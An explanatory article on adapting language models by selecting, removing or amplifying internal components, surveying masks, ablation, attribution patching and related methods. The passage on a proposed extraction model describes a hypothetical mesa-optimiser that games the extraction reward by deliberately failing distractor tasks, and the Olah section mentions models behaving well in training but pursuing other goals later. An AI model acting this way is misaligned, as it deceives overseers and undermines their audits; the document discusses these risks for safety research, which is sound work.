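# Adapting a language model to a task by selecting its internal components instead of fine-tuning it

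## What would it mean to adapt a model by choosing among its parts?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Companies and research groups train such a model once on a very large body of general text, then adapt it to narrower jobs, such as answering medical questions or writing code. They usually do this by putting instructions and examples into the model's input (prompting) or by training the model further on examples of the job (fine-tuning). Some researchers have tried another approach, based on the guess that the general model already contains the parts needed for the job, mixed in with parts for many other jobs. If so, one could look for the relevant parts and keep, remove, strengthen or copy them without retraining anything.

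### From text to a next-token prediction

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that takes any stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. For example, after "so long and thanks for", it should give "all" a high probability and "of" a low one. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To produce a longer text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Training adjusts numbers called parameters, most of which are weights. Current models have anywhere from under a billion to many trillions of parameters.

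Almost every large language model today is a transformer. A transformer turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to each vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the whole update in one line:

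$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $f_i^l$ is what its feed-forward neurons add. The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns weights that add up to one across that position and all earlier ones. It uses these weights to average the vectors at those positions, transforms the average, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with the word "sharp", which can describe a debate or the lines of a bridge. Heads can bring in information from the surrounding words that shows which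 sense applies.

Feed-forward neurons work on one position at a time. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a neuron as a pair of weight vectors, a key and a value. The match between the key and the residual stream sets the neuron's activation, a single number. The neuron multiplies its value vector by that number and adds the result to the stream. For instance, once a head has brought "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", neurons there can combine the two into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge.

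Because the stream is a sum, removing a part is well defined as leaving out its term and running the rest of the network. Treating the parts as a sum can also mislead, since later layers compute their own terms from what earlier layers added. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which the text runs A B C A B and the model should continue with C. One head adds to each position a trace of the token before it, so the position of C carries a trace of B. A head in a later layer matches the current B against those traces and picks out C. If the earlier head is deleted, the later one is still intact but has no traces to match.

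A component here is any part of the network that one can change without changing the rest. It is usually an attention head or a neuron, but it can be as small as a single weight. It can also be a whole "expert" in a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each feed-forward block into many experts and uses a router to activate only a few for each token.

### What pretraining, prompting and fine-tuning change

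Pretraining sets all the weights. They start at random values, and gradient descent repeatedly adjusts them. At each step, the training program measures the error in the model's next-token predictions, works out which direction to move each weight to lower that error, and moves it slightly that way. This teaches the model a good deal besides grammar. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The square root of 4 is", which a model can complete reliably only if it has picked up some arithmetic.

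Prompting changes the input text, and therefore the vectors that flow through the layers, but leaves the weights unchanged. A question works as a prompt because an answer is a probable continuation of it.

Fine-tuning resumes gradient descent on examples of the task, which changes some or all of the weights. *Adapting by Pruning* (Gao, Colombo and Wang, 2021) lists two variants that use fewer resources and leave the pretrained weights frozen: feature extraction, which trains only a few new layers on top of the model, and adapters, which are new trainable layers between the old ones. Choosing among components also leaves the weights frozen, but it is unusual because the adaptation consists almost entirely of parts the model already had.

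In this literature, "without fine-tuning" means without additional fine-tuning for the task at hand. The models that people adapt have usually already been through instruction tuning, which is training on a very large number of questions and answers after pretraining. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, 2026), for example, uses instruction-tuned versions of three small models.

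### The proposal and its four operations

To adapt a pretrained model to a task by choosing among its parts, one first finds the subsystem, the set of components that together carry out the capability the task requires. The search can use mechanistic interpretability (the study of how networks compute what they compute) or trial and error. One then changes which components act, or how strongly, without changing their weights. If this works, a single general model can replace many specialised ones, with different component settings for each task. Gao and colleagues propose a version for mobile phones, in which a user downloads the base model once and then only a small file for each new task.

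The change can take four forms. One is to keep only some components and switch off the rest. A mask is the list of zeros and ones that records which components or weights stay active, and a subnetwork is what remains of the model under the mask. Another form is to remove a few components and keep the rest, as Nguyen and colleagues do when they switch off at most three attention heads out of several hundred. These two forms are formally the same operation, but keeping only a small part makes sense if that part is enough for the task, whereas removing a small part makes sense if it is getting in the way.

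One can also amplify a component by multiplying its output by a factor above one. Zhang and colleagues describe work in which researchers amplified neurons that are active mainly for one language, to make a multilingual model's output in that language more stable. The remaining operation is to copy components, or the weight changes that carry a skill, from another model. A common method is to subtract a pretrained model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and add the difference, known as a task vector, to a model that lacks the skill. This method still depends on someone having fine-tuned the donor model.

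### Three meanings of "without fine-tuning"

The phrase covers procedures that differ a lot in what they need.

The lightest methods choose components from activation statistics. They run the model on text of the relevant kind, record which components respond strongly, and select those. In one study described in a survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers compared the average activation of neurons on positive and negative texts, then switched off the neurons typical of the style they wanted to avoid. Zhang and colleagues call such methods "training-free but data-dependent" and warn that strong activation is weak evidence of importance, since a later layer may cancel what a neuron adds.

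Other procedures use labelled examples to choose components. Nguyen and colleagues first switch off each head one at a time, scoring the model on a discovery set, the examples set aside for making the choice. They then take the ten most promising heads and try removing every pair and triple among them. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, has 28 layers of 24 heads, so the search requires 672 single removals and 165 combinations, or 837 runs through a discovery set that holds 2,000 examples for most of their tasks. The search computes no gradients, but it still fits the model to data because it uses the correct answers to choose which heads to remove. The researchers therefore fix the choice before measuring its effect on a separate held-out set.

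The remaining case is a mask optimised by gradient descent. Gao and colleagues worked with BERT, an early transformer from Google. They paired every pretrained weight $w$ with a number $\theta$ and multiplied the weight by $\sigma(t\theta)$, an S-shaped function that is close to zero for negative $\theta$ and close to one for positive $\theta$. They froze the weights and used gradient descent to adjust the $\theta$ values to lower the error on the task. The constant $t$ sets how steep the curve is. A steep curve closely approximates an on/off switch but has almost no gradient away from zero, so the method uses a large $t$ to compute the model's output and a smaller one to compute the gradient. After training, the method keeps the weights with a positive $\theta$ and removes the rest. The researchers also trained a small output network for each task, about 0.5% of the model's size.

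Learning a mask is a form of training. It needs labelled data, an error measure and gradient descent, and it has as many adjustable numbers as there are weights to mask. The stored weights don't change, but multiplying a weight by zero has the same effect as setting it to zero. The main difference from fine-tuning is that each weight can only keep its old value or become zero. A learned mask is therefore little help to someone who lacks the labelled data or computing power for fine-tuning, but it may save a lot of storage for someone who wants to keep many adapted models.

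### Necessary, sufficient and specific

Researchers use ablation to check whether a set of components is the subsystem behind a capability. They replace the components' output with something uninformative and see what changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output, or its output on some other input. Zero is the simplest, but it can give later layers vectors unlike any that occur in normal operation. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that using the average reduces this risk.

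Components are necessary for a task if removing them harms it, sufficient if they can do the task without the rest of the model, and specific if removing them does not harm other tasks. Components can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. As an invented example, suppose someone suspects that five heads in a model handle translation from French, and measures the following percentages of correct answers.

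| | French translation | Arithmetic | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Five heads off | 20 | 57 | 68 |
| All other heads off | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Barez and colleagues define a score for each property. Necessity is one minus the ratio of the score after ablation to the original score, here 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. Sufficiency is the score with only the chosen components active, divided by the original score, or 8/80 = 0.10. Specificity is the effect on the target task divided by the total effect on all measured tasks, which is 60/(60 + 3 + 2), or about 0.92. The five heads are largely necessary for translation and highly specific to it, but far from sufficient.

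These scores can mislead. On yes/no questions, where guessing gets half the answers right, a model that falls from 80% to 50% has lost the whole capability, but the necessity score is only 0.375. The specificity score depends on which other tasks researchers chose to test. Redundancy is probably the worst problem. As Kadem and Zheng point out, if two components do the same work, removing either one changes little but removing both changes a lot, so testing them one at a time would make both look unimportant.

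The four operations also require different properties. Keeping only a subsystem requires sufficiency. Amplifying one requires specificity, because otherwise the side effects grow along with the benefit. Removing heads to improve performance on a task requires neither. These heads have a negative necessity score because the model does better without them.

Whether a model has task-specific components depends on its modularity, the degree to which different capabilities rely on different components. A demanding test of modularity is double dissociation, in which ablating one part must harm mainly task A and ablating another must harm mainly task B. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) applies this test to small recurrent networks, an older design that processes its input step by step. In large language models, modularity is a matter of degree. *Modular Cognitive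 Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an example of high modularity, in which ablating neurons selective for language tasks disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%.

### What there is to store

Part of the appeal is that each task needs little storage. For a model with 3 billion 16-bit weights and 672 attention heads, a fully fine-tuned copy takes 48 billion bits, or 6 gigabytes. A mask with one bit per weight takes 3 billion bits, or 375 megabytes. If the model is adapted by removing three heads, the choice of heads fits in 26 bits, because there are 672 × 671 × 670 / 6 = 50,351,840 ways to pick them. For ten tasks, the fine-tuned copies take 60 gigabytes, while selecting components takes one 6-gigabyte base model plus either 3.75 gigabytes of masks or about 33 bytes of head choices.

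Fine-tuning that saves a full copy of the model uses the most storage, however. An adapter that adds 3% more weights takes 180 megabytes, less than half the size of the mask. Reducing storage also doesn't necessarily reduce memory use or increase speed, since the base model still has to run.

These sizes also matter for judging where an adapted model's ability comes from. A 26-bit choice can hold almost no information about a task, so if switching off three heads raises accuracy on held-out examples, the ability must already have been in the weights. A 3-billion-bit mask can hold much more. The earlier experiments that inspired Gao and colleagues found that a well-chosen mask could make a network with random, untrained weights perform well. So a learned mask that does well on a task does not by itself show that the model had the ability before masking.

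## Where did the proposal come from, and what was it meant to achieve?

The idea of adapting a model by choosing among its parts combines pieces from software engineering and AI safety research, and has no single founding text. The people who contributed to it often had different goals.

### Modules from an image classifier

Programmers once wrote software as single long programs, then learned to divide it into modules they could reuse or replace. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (Pan, 2021) applied the same idea to image classifiers, splitting a trained network into one module for each kind of object it recognises.

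To build a module for cats, for example, the method runs training images of cats through the network and removes the nodes that stay at or below zero for all of them. The remaining network would tend to classify any picture as a cat, so the method also uses some images of other objects to help the module recognize pictures that aren't of cats. It then turns the result into a yes/no classifier, which can be combined with other modules to make a new classifier. Splitting a network this way lowered accuracy by 1.77%, but reusing modules across different datasets lowered it by 7.63%, and Pan added an option to retrain the modules for such cases.

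One of Pan's examples was Google's photo app, which had labelled a Black woman as a gorilla. Google suppressed the label. Pan suggested removing the faulty module or replacing it with one from a model without the fault, but conceded that removal alone would not correct the underlying misclassification.

An image classifier is a convenient case because its designers have listed the classes and given each its own output. No such list exists for a language model's capabilities, which all share the same output.

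### One model or many?

A language model may not have separate parts. Researchers raised this question in a 2021 report on foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many uses. Their example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do simple sums and write short programs although it was trained only to predict the next token.

The researchers described two extremes. GPT-3 might be one model that uses a limited set of general mechanisms across all its tasks, or it might be many models, a collection of independent experts in the same network. They thought the weights GPT-3 uses for arithmetic probably have little to do with the ones it uses to translate English into French, but they considered the general question open. They suggested investigating it by finding the mechanism that adds two numbers, then checking whether the model uses the same mechanism when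 the sum is part of a word problem.

The researchers wanted to explain how adapted models work. People adapt one foundation model in many ways, and if the adapted versions share mechanisms, researchers can study those mechanisms once instead of studying each version separately. Elsewhere, the same researchers listed masks among the ways to adapt a model with little storage, but masking did not require knowing what any part of the model does.

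A model built from a few general mechanisms is easier to understand than a collection of independent experts would be. But it is harder to cut down by selecting parts, since any one task may need most of the mechanisms.

Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb took up the question a year later in *Graph-based Neural Modules to Inspect Attention-based Architectures* (2022). They speculated that a model's weights might contain many virtual sub-models, possibly one for each task, but said it was unclear how far current models work this way. They also mentioned building larger models from pretrained components. But this was a position paper, mostly about tools that would let experts view and edit a model's internal state as a graph.

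### A smaller part to audit

Safety researchers had a separate reason to want models that could be split into parts. In *Interpretability*, a topic prompt for a 2021 call for research proposals by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Chris Olah asked for work towards turning trained networks into algorithms that people can read. He was concerned mainly with safety problems that nobody has thought to test for, including the possibility that a model behaves well during training and pursues different goals afterwards. Programmers find unexpected faults in software partly by reading the code, and auditors might do the same with a network if someone could first reverse-engineer it.

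The obstacle was the size of the networks, since the largest piece of one that anyone had reverse-engineered at the time had about 50,000 parameters. Olah suggested that modularity might offer a shortcut, because auditors could then examine only the parts relevant to safety. The prompt gives a fictional example of a big success, in which researchers find that the neurons responsible for social reasoning make up only 0.1% of the model, and that any deliberate attempt to mislead people would show up there. Even then, in GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, auditors would have to understand 175 million of them, 3,500 times as many as in the largest piece anyone had understood.

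Olah's aim was to audit the model, which would stay whole. Auditing and adaptation place different requirements on a subsystem. An auditor needs the 0.1% to contain all of the model's social reasoning, since deception could otherwise go on in the remaining 99.9%, but doesn't need that part to be able to run alone. Someone who wants to extract the part and use it needs it to work with little or no help from the rest, but can ignore any duplicate of its functions elsewhere in the original model.

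### A proposal to extract the useful part

A post on an online forum for alignment researchers turned the idea of isolating part of a model into a general method for extracting the subnetwork behind any task, with the eventual aim of extracting one that represents human values. The motivation was outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI system a goal that matches what people actually want. Some people had suggested that a powerful model might contain a subnetwork representing human values, even if the model as a whole does not act on them, and that interpretability tools could locate it.

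The method trains a second network, the extraction model, to select components of the large model. The extraction model receives the large model's weights and a dataset for the task $T$. It reads the weights in small portions, because there are far too many to take in at once, and then picks out a subnetwork $S$.

The next step is to place the subnetwork $S$ inside an assister model, which has four parts in sequence: a pretrained encoder that turns the input into general-purpose features, some new layers with random weights, $S$ itself, and more new layers with random weights. $S$ may have relied on general features that other parts of the large model computed. The encoder supplies these features, so the extraction model does not have to include those parts in $S$.

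The procedure then fine-tunes the assister on the task, and also on $n$ unrelated distractor tasks $D_1, \dots, D_n$. The extraction model learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries out selections and adjusts itself towards those that earn a higher reward. Writing $P(X)$ for the assister's performance on task $X$ after fine-tuning on it, the reward is

$$R = P(T) - a\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(D_i) - b\,|S|$$

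The first term rewards subnetworks that help with the task. The second subtracts the average performance on the distractors, because a subnetwork could also score well by being a good starting point for learning any task. The third subtracts the size of the subnetwork, $|S|$. The author expected small subnetworks to be easier to analyse and less likely to carry over something dangerous from the large model. The constants $a$ and $b$ weight the second and third terms.

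Suppose, as an invented example, that $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.2 for every million weights. The extraction model tries two subnetworks for translation:

| | Translation | Distractor average | Size (million weights) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork A | 80 | 70 | 50 | 80 − 35 − 10 = 35 |
| Subnetwork B | 75 | 40 | 10 | 75 − 20 − 2 = 53 |

B wins although it translates slightly worse, because it is smaller and much less useful for other things.

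The plan was to train the extraction model on one task after another until it could find a subnetwork for any dataset it received. Researchers would then continue training it on a dataset that seems to require a model of human values, perhaps raising $b$ over time to find the smallest subnetwork that still works.

The proposed method still requires fine-tuning. The new layers around the subnetwork start out random, so gradient descent must train them before they are useful. The post does not specify whether the subnetwork's own weights stay frozen during this training. With ten distractors, scoring a single candidate takes eleven fine-tuning runs. That much computation might be worthwhile if the extraction model eventually handled new tasks with little further training, but the post reports no experiment testing whether it can.

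The trained layers also make the result harder to interpret. If the assister does well, the skill may have come from the subnetwork, or the encoder and the new layers may have learned it from the task's data. Researchers could check by replacing the subnetwork with a random one of the same size. The distractors raise a separate problem, related to the question of one model or many. If translation and summarising rely on the same mechanism, using summarising as a distractor penalises the extraction model for including something that translation needs.

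The author worried about deception. The large model might contain a mesa-optimiser, a learned part that pursues a goal of its own. Such a part could get itself extracted by performing very well on $T$ and deliberately failing the distractors, since that pattern earns a high reward. The author suggested comparing the subnetworks extracted for different tasks to see whether they share weights, and adding a term to the reward that favours differences between them. A part that tried to get into every selection would then stand out. However, a harmless mechanism that many tasks need would also stand out, and the extra term would push the extraction model to leave that mechanism out. The remedy therefore seems to work best if the model's capabilities are already fairly separate.

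### From extraction to reuse

Later writers dropped the assister and treated the parts as things to select and combine within a model. In *Configurable Foundation Models*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the functional parts of a model "bricks". Emergent bricks are groups of neurons that take on a function during pretraining, while customised bricks are parts that developers train and add afterwards. For each instruction, the system would select the bricks it needs and run only those. Choosing among emergent bricks is close to the proposal in its pure form, but customised bricks include adapters and other products of fine-tuning, so a "configurable" model can still involve a lot of training.

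Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) described similar hopes in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from many organisations, in a section on making better use of what models have learned. Knowing how a model produces its output could show which computations it can skip without changing the result. Knowing which components contribute to a task could lead to new training methods that adjust few parameters. The reviewers also hoped that understanding different models would help people recombine what those models have learned, by merging their parameters or transferring internal representations from one to another.

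The review also describes findings that make selection look more plausible. In one study, fine-tuning improved capabilities mostly by strengthening mechanisms the model already had. In others, fine-tuning hid capabilities of the original model, and simple changes brought them back. If fine-tuning often works by adjusting existing mechanisms, adjusting them directly might give some of the same benefit. But Sharkey and colleagues write in terms of what interpretability "could" do, and they acknowledge that interpretability-based methods did not yet outperform methods that ignore a model's internals.

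### Cheaper, smaller or safer

People who want to choose among a model's parts have had several motives, and success at one does not bring success at the others.

Some researchers want to reduce the computation needed for adaptation. Pan estimated that reusing and replacing modules caused about 37 times less carbon emissions than training a model from scratch. For a language model, the more relevant comparison is with fine-tuning, which already takes far less computation than pretraining. Xiao and colleagues hoped that adding or updating a few bricks would let models keep up with new tasks and knowledge without retraining all their weights. The saving depends on how much work it takes to find the right parts. A search that needs thousands of fine-tuning runs would save computation only if its results served a great many tasks.

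Others want a smaller model to run. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) point out in *EMO* that many applications need only a narrow set of capabilities, such as writing code, but have to serve the full model. Xiao and colleagues wanted models suited to phones and personal computers. This goal requires discarding most of the model and still having something that works. Switching off a few heads barely reduces the model's size, and a mask that zeroes weights scattered across the network helps only if the software and hardware can take advantage of the zeros.

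The safety motive is to leave out unwanted behaviour. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, suggest that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge useful for building biological weapons, and may be easier to understand and verify. More speculatively, they add that a system needs a wide range of skills to operate autonomously, so an ecosystem of narrow tools might reduce the risk that people lose control of AI. They note that creating narrow systems would be trivial if each skill had its own set of neurons, but this is often not the case.

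Success is harder to verify when the goal is safety than when it is lower cost or smaller size. A company that wants a small coding model can measure how well the model codes, and it matters little if the model still knows some Roman history. But good coding results don't show that a dangerous capability is gone. Someone has to test the remaining model for that capability and check that a little further training does not bring it back.

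Selection might also make a model better at the task. Xiao and colleagues mention that knowledge from different domains can conflict inside one model and lower its performance, in which case switching off the right part would help. Nguyen and colleagues test a version of this idea, that removing a few attention heads can raise accuracy. Higher accuracy could be useful even if the adapted model were no smaller or safer than the original.

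## How are the parts behind a capability found and tested?

All of these aims depend on finding the right parts first. Besides learning a mask by gradient descent, researchers have at least six ways to look for them. The one that needs the least compute records which neurons respond to which texts. Others remove components and measure the resulting loss, or estimate that loss without removing anything. Another breaks the weights into new pieces.

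### Neurons that prefer one kind of text

A neuron that responds much more strongly to code than to ordinary prose is an obvious candidate for a coding subsystem. To find such neurons, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, ran models on texts from several domains and recorded each neuron's average activation, ignoring its sign. If $M_{d,n}$ is the average for neuron $n$ on domain $d$, and there are $K$ domains, the neuron's share for that domain is

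$$\sigma_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'=1}^{K} M_{d',n}}$$

Suppose a neuron averages 8 on code, 1 on English, 0.5 on Spanish and 0.5 on Chinese. These averages add up to 10, so its shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. A neuron with no preference would have a share of 0.25 for each domain. Armstrong and colleagues treat a share above 0.60 as a strong preference, so this neuron would count as selective for code.

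The method needs some text from each domain but no correct answers, and it scores every neuron in a single run through the texts. In a pilot with full multiple-choice questions, the model's internal vectors grouped by the letter it was about to answer rather than by subject, so the researchers left out the answer options. They also set aside the 0.1% of neurons that were most active overall, because removing those damages every domain.

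The share is only a relative measure. A neuron that averages 0.08, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005 has the same shares as the one above, although its activations are a hundred times weaker. The result also depends on how the domains are divided. If Python and Java counted separately and the first neuron averaged 8 on each, its share for Python would be 8/18, or 0.44, and it would no longer pass the threshold.

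### Why preference does not show need

A more serious problem is that the model may not need a neuron that responds strongly. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) tested this on LAPE, a 2024 method that selects neurons whose probability of activating is concentrated in particular languages. They set the selected neurons to zero in Llama 2 7B, Meta's 2023 model, and gave the model multiple-choice tests in three languages. For comparison, they removed the same number of random neurons, and then neurons chosen by their own method, CRANE. CRANE traces the model's output score back through the layers to the neurons that contributed to it, and selects those whose contributions are distinctively concentrated for one language. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the language each set of neurons was supposed to serve.

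| Language | Whole model | LAPE neurons off | Random neurons off | CRANE neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.8 | 45.8 | 42.5 | 34.8 |
| Vietnamese | 37.2 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 22.3 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 34.1 | 31.7 | 33.1 |

Removing the LAPE neurons changed the scores by at most about one point, and did less damage than removing random ones. Random sets probably do more harm because they include neurons that work on every kind of text.

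CRANE found neurons that mattered for English and Vietnamese, but disabling its Chinese neurons hurt performance less than disabling random ones. The Chinese test may partly explain this. Its questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the intact model scored less than ten points above that.

Activation selectivity can still be useful despite these results. The researchers who proposed LAPE had reported that switching off its neurons harmed the target language, and Armstrong and colleagues found large language-specific damage when they removed neurons with high shares. They measured how well the model predicted ordinary text, whereas the table reports multiple-choice tests. A model might get much worse at writing Chinese and still pick the right option about as often. So a high share is a reason to test a neuron, and the test should measure the ability someone wants from the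 model.

### Removing components one at a time

The direct test is to ablate each component in turn. For the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, this takes 1,024 evaluations. A more careful search removes the head whose loss hurts performance most, tests all the others again with that head off, and repeats until it has found five heads, which takes about 5,120 evaluations. Even the smaller Llama 3.2 3B has 229,376 neurons in its feed-forward layers, so Zhang and colleagues recommend estimates that take less computation for the first screening.

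The method overlooks components that have backups, and it is also easy to implement incorrectly. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes a mistake in an existing program. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, each layer has 12 attention heads that produce 64 numbers each. The layer joins these into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a matrix, which mixes the heads' outputs. Removing a head requires zeroing its 64 numbers before the mixing, but the program zeroed 64 numbers afterwards, when each already contained contributions from all 12 heads. On a simple copying task, the effects measured in the two ways were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

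The best replacement value depends on the purpose. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) notes that an average or a value from another input often suits the study of a mechanism, while zero shows what happens when a group of heads is completely off. Zero is therefore the relevant test for adapting a model by switching heads off permanently, because those heads will output zero whenever the adapted model runs.

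### Estimating every removal at once

Attribution patching avoids separate removals by using gradients. It needs minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ in one detail that changes the correct answer. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The score of neuron $i$, as *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* defines it, is

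$$\text{score}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activation on each input, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". The gradient shows how much that preference changes when the activation changes slightly.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and the gradient is 0.4. Its score is (3.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 1.0, which means that putting the plural activation into the run with the singular sentence should raise the preference for "are" by about 1.0. Suppose a second neuron has activations of 4.0 and 0.5 and a gradient of 0.01, for a score of 0.035. Activation selectivity would rank the second neuron higher because it responds more strongly to the plural, even though the choice of verb hardly depends on it.

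Each pair takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many neurons the model has. Preparing the data is harder, because the two inputs must have the same number of tokens, and the researchers kept only pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly. It is unclear how to write such pairs for a task like drafting a legal argument.

The method also misses components that respond the same way to both inputs. With "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", a neuron that responds to addition may have the same activation on both, which gives it a score of zero even if the model cannot add without it. Attribution patching finds components that separate one answer from another, and these may be only some of the components the task needs. This matters most to someone who wants to keep only the selected components.

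Attribution patching's scores are also linear estimates of effects that may not be linear. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared them with the effects of replacing the activations. Across fourteen combinations of model and task, the average error for the five most important components ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. One head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by the estimate. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) had earlier described two ways the method can miss important components. A head's attention may be so concentrated on one position that the gradient is a poor guide to larger changes, or a component's positive and negative effects may cancel out.

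Zhang and Wang's remedy is to add a term for the curvature. For a single neuron whose activation changes by $\delta$, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \delta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} + \frac{1}{2}\,\delta^2\,\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial z^2}$$

In the example above, $\delta$ is 2.5. If the second derivative is −0.16, the correction is ½ × 6.25 × (−0.16) = −0.5, and the estimate falls from 1.0 to 0.5. The correction takes one extra backward pass per component, so they suggest applying it only where it is large relative to the first estimate. It moved the misplaced GPT-2 head from 27th to 12th. In one small model it overshot and raised the average error from 22% to 47%, until they split the change into five smaller steps. A corrected score is still an estimate, so researchers usually go on to actually ablate the highest-scoring components.

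### Removing random groups

Another way to reduce the number of evaluations is to remove many components at once and work out afterwards which ones mattered. Suppose a model scores 80. It scores 50 without heads A and B, 79 without B and C, and 51 without A and C. The simplest explanation is that A contributes about 30 points and the others almost nothing, although no run removed A alone.

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, apply this idea to attention heads. They run the model $m$ times, each time with a different random group of heads off, and then solve

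$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\ \frac{1}{2m}\left\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\right\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x\rVert_1$$

The vector $y$ holds the $m$ scores, $\beta_0$ is the score of the whole model, and $\Phi$ is a table of zeros and ones showing which heads were off in each run. Each entry of $x$ is the estimated effect of removing one head. The first term makes the estimates fit the scores, and the second penalises the total size of the effects, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. This form of regression is called the Lasso.

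The method assumes that only a few heads matter much for the task and that their effects roughly add up. Under these assumptions, the number of runs needed grows with $k \log(N/k)$, where $k$ is the number of important heads and $N$ the total number of heads. For five heads out of 1,024, this is about 27, multiplied by an unknown constant. Bair and colleagues used 100 to 400 runs, with 100 examples per run for mathematics and code. In one comparison on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, switching off the five heads found with 100 runs lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 48 points. Five heads found by testing all 1,024 separately gave the same drop, and those found by the full search, which took 5,120 runs, gave a drop of 55 points.

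The exact list of heads is less reliable than one would expect from these figures. On average, the method found a third of the top five heads from the one-by-one search with 100 runs, and just over half with 300. The damage is still similar because two heads account for most of it, with a combined drop of 35 points. The other three may not matter to someone who wants to switch off a capability, but their place on the list is weak evidence about what they do.

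Backups remain a problem. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) uses the same kind of regression with 200 runs, each of which removes about 5% of the heads. Two given heads would both be removed in 200 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.5 runs on average, so a head and its backup would often never be removed together. Removing larger groups would help, but may break the model in ways unrelated to the task. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) first removed 32 heads at a time, then repeated the test with 8 at a time to reduce this damage. It also measured every combination of the five heads it selected, which takes only 31 runs and shows whether their effects are additive.

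### Grouping neurons without naming a task

The methods so far start from a known task or domain. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, instead look for groups of neurons that are active on the same texts, without deciding in advance what the groups are for. Their algorithm, IterD, starts from a table of every neuron's average activation on every text, rescaled so that neurons are comparable. It divides the neurons and the texts together into $K$ modules, each of which pairs a set of neurons $U_k$ with a set of texts $S_k$. The aim is to maximise

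$$\mathcal{L} = \xi \times B, \qquad B = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|U_k|\,|S_k|}}$$

The first factor, $\xi$, is the average activation of neurons on the texts in their own module. The second, $B$, rewards modules of similar size, measured as the number of neurons times the number of texts. Two modules of size 50 give $B = 50$, while sizes of 99 and 1 give about 2. Without $B$, the algorithm could put almost everything in one module and leave a few tiny ones.

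IterD starts from a rough clustering. It keeps the texts fixed and moves each neuron in turn to whichever module gives the highest $\mathcal{L}$. It then keeps the neurons fixed and does the same for the texts, repeating both steps until nothing moves. With ten modules in Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, it reached an $\mathcal{L}$ of 20.8, against 12.9 for K-means, a standard clustering method. This shows that IterD is better at maximising its own objective, but not that the model is really built from these modules.

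The method needs varied texts but no labels, so it is useful when nobody has a list of the model's capabilities. However, someone must choose the number of modules, and the preference for modules of similar size has no clear basis in how models work. Each neuron belongs to only one module, so the grouping cannot directly show that a neuron serves several capabilities, though Yu and colleagues suggest looking for secondary memberships afterwards. Like activation selectivity, the grouping is based on which neurons are active, so ablation is needed to show that a task needs a module.

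### Breaking up the weights

Heads and neurons may simply be the wrong pieces. One computation can span several heads, and one neuron can take part in many computations. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire, describe a method that learns new pieces from the weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum

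$$W = \Delta + \sum_{c} u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each term $u_c v_c^{\top}$ is a rank-one matrix, so it responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. $\Delta$ is whatever the terms leave out, and training keeps it small.

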